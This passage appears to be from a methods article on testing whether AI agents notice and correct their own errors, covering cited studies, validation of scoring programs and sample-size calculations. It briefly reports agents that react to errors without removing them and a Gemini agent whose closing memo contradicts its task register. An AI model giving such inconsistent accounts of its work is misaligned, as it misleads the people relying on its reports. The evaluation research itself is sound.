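The agents noticed an earlier error in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them (68%). With so few cases, the true share could easily be anywhere from 54% to 79%. Three language models judged whether an agent had noticed an error, and a person agreed with them on 56 of 60 stages.

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, used a design that would work well for testing corrections. They had agents write programs that play games, manage a simulated service or compile reports, along with checks that should raise an alarm if something goes wrong. They then changed the environment so that the programs failed. They called the agents back to attempt a repair whether or not the checks had raised an alarm, so they could measure detection and repair on the same failures.

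With gpt-6.1-sol in Codex, the checks missed 52% to 89% of the failures in four of the five domains. Once called, the agent repaired 69 of 77 missed failures in one game and all 92 in two other domains. It did about as well when the call contained no information as when it included a report. The agent could therefore fix most of these failures but seldom learned of them. When Cao and colleagues told it that only the checks would call it back, the share of failures the checks missed fell from 69% to 6% in the game and from 95% to zero in the reporting task. But each repair involved a single program, with no stale copies elsewhere.

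Asking a model to look again can help even when the prompt gives no details. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in model answers and asked other models to improve the answers. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. Even without feedback, Gemini was told to improve the answer, so the 86.3% does not measure spontaneous correction.

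In ordinary work, corrections that an agent handles alone may be rare and small. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces who introduced, caught and fixed each error in three experiments. The same participant filled all three roles in only 7% to 13% of the corrections. Most of these corrected a mistaken statement and required no change to code or settings.

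No published study seems to compare the two kinds of correction on the same linked artifacts while scoring omissions and damage separately. Zhang et al. used linked artifacts but only one trigger. Cao et al. and Don-Yehiya et al. varied the trigger, but not on linked artifacts.

### Noticing and finishing need separate scores

An agent's completion rate can look better for errors it notices itself than for errors a user reports, because the ones it notices may be easier to correct. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 corrections when a user reports the error. Without a report, it notices the error in only 20 of the same 100 projects and completes 15 of those corrections. Its completion rate is 75% after noticing an error itself, compared with 60% after a report. But if it completed 17 of those same 20 corrections when a user reported the errors, it did slightly worse on its own. The tester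 should therefore compare the same projects with and without a user report, and also give the overall completion rates, which here are 60% with a report and 15% without one.

Agents don't always show that they have noticed an error, so Duan and colleagues recorded noticing separately from recovery. An agent sometimes resolves an error just by continuing its task, without mentioning it. An agent can also react to an error without removing it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found some response to a problem in 34 of them, but only 4 of the responses removed even part of the faulty information. The typical response was a new plan based on the same mistaken belief.

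The tester also has to score every artifact, because one may look right while another is still wrong. In one of Liu and colleagues' projects from November 2026, a Gemini agent acknowledged in its closing memo that some calibration data had arrived, but its task register still listed the data as missing. Anyone following the register would have asked for the data again.

### Checking the scoring program

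Before testing any agent, the tester should try the scoring program on files whose correct verdict is already known. Wu and Wu used three kinds:

| Test file | Correct verdict | Easy tier | Hard tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Accept | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Unchanged starting file | Reject | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Correct edit with unrelated damage | Reject | 50 of 50 | Part of a mixed set of 12 faulty files, all rejected |

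The unchanged files are included to expose a scoring program that passes everything, and the damaged files confirm that the program checks more than the requested change. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) reports a similar trial in which the scoring program caught all 48 planted errors in protected behaviour and passed all 48 matching cases that had no error.

These trials don't show whether the program rejects good work, because whoever writes the reference answers usually has the checks in mind, so the tester also needs correct answers in unexpected forms. In the 88.2% example, an abstract with "400 of the 500 questions" should pass, as "four in five" does. Wu and Wu recommend such a set, with paraphrases and equivalent formulas, but haven't built one. They also propose that two people review 72 of the products' results without knowing the product or the automatic verdict.

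*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 210 document tasks, on which GPT-5.5 in Codex did best with 67.1%. A human reviewer agreed with the scoring program on 122 of 128 results. In the other six, the program had accepted three bad files and rejected three good ones. Jiang and colleagues also damaged correct files in 180 controlled ways, and the program caught 174. It missed 2 of the 36 cases of damage to protected content, which a test using only obviously broken files would not have revealed.

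A language model used as the judge should compare each place with the recorded correct content, rather than pick the version that seems better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between two answers, only one of which had fixed the planted error. For answers by Gemini 3 Flash, it chose the fixed one just 54.6% of the time.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose one agent completes 60% of its corrections and another completes 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference (80% power) with a test at the 5% significance level, the tester needs the following number of independent tasks for each agent:

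n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.75 and p is their average, 0.675, which gives about 152 tasks per agent. With only 50 tasks per agent, the chance of detecting the difference falls to about 36%. Detecting a difference between 60% and 65% would take about 1,470 tasks per agent.

Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed to compare them. If 20% of the tasks are completed only by the better agent and 5% only by the weaker one, about 85 shared tasks are enough. The saving is smaller when the agents disagree more often.

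Tasks that resemble one another, by contrast, increase the number of tasks needed. With m tasks per workspace and a correlation of r between their results, the number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r. For 13 tasks per workspace and a modest correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.2, which raises 152 tasks to about 335. New workspaces therefore provide more information than new variations on an old one.

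Running each task several times gives a steadier estimate for that task, but it can't replace testing on more tasks. In NetArtifactBench, 27.7% of agent-task pairs had both passes and failures over five runs. GPT-5.4 nano passed 59.6% of the tasks on its first run but only 45.4% over all five.

Errors that agents find by themselves take the most runs to study. Suppose the tester wants to compare how often agents finish self-started and user-requested corrections, and again expects rates of 60% and 75%. The comparison needs about 152 corrections of each kind. If agents noticed their errors as rarely as they did in FeatureArc, collecting 152 self-started corrections would take about 3,000 runs. The tester could lower that number by planting more obvious errors, but the result would then apply only to obvious errors.
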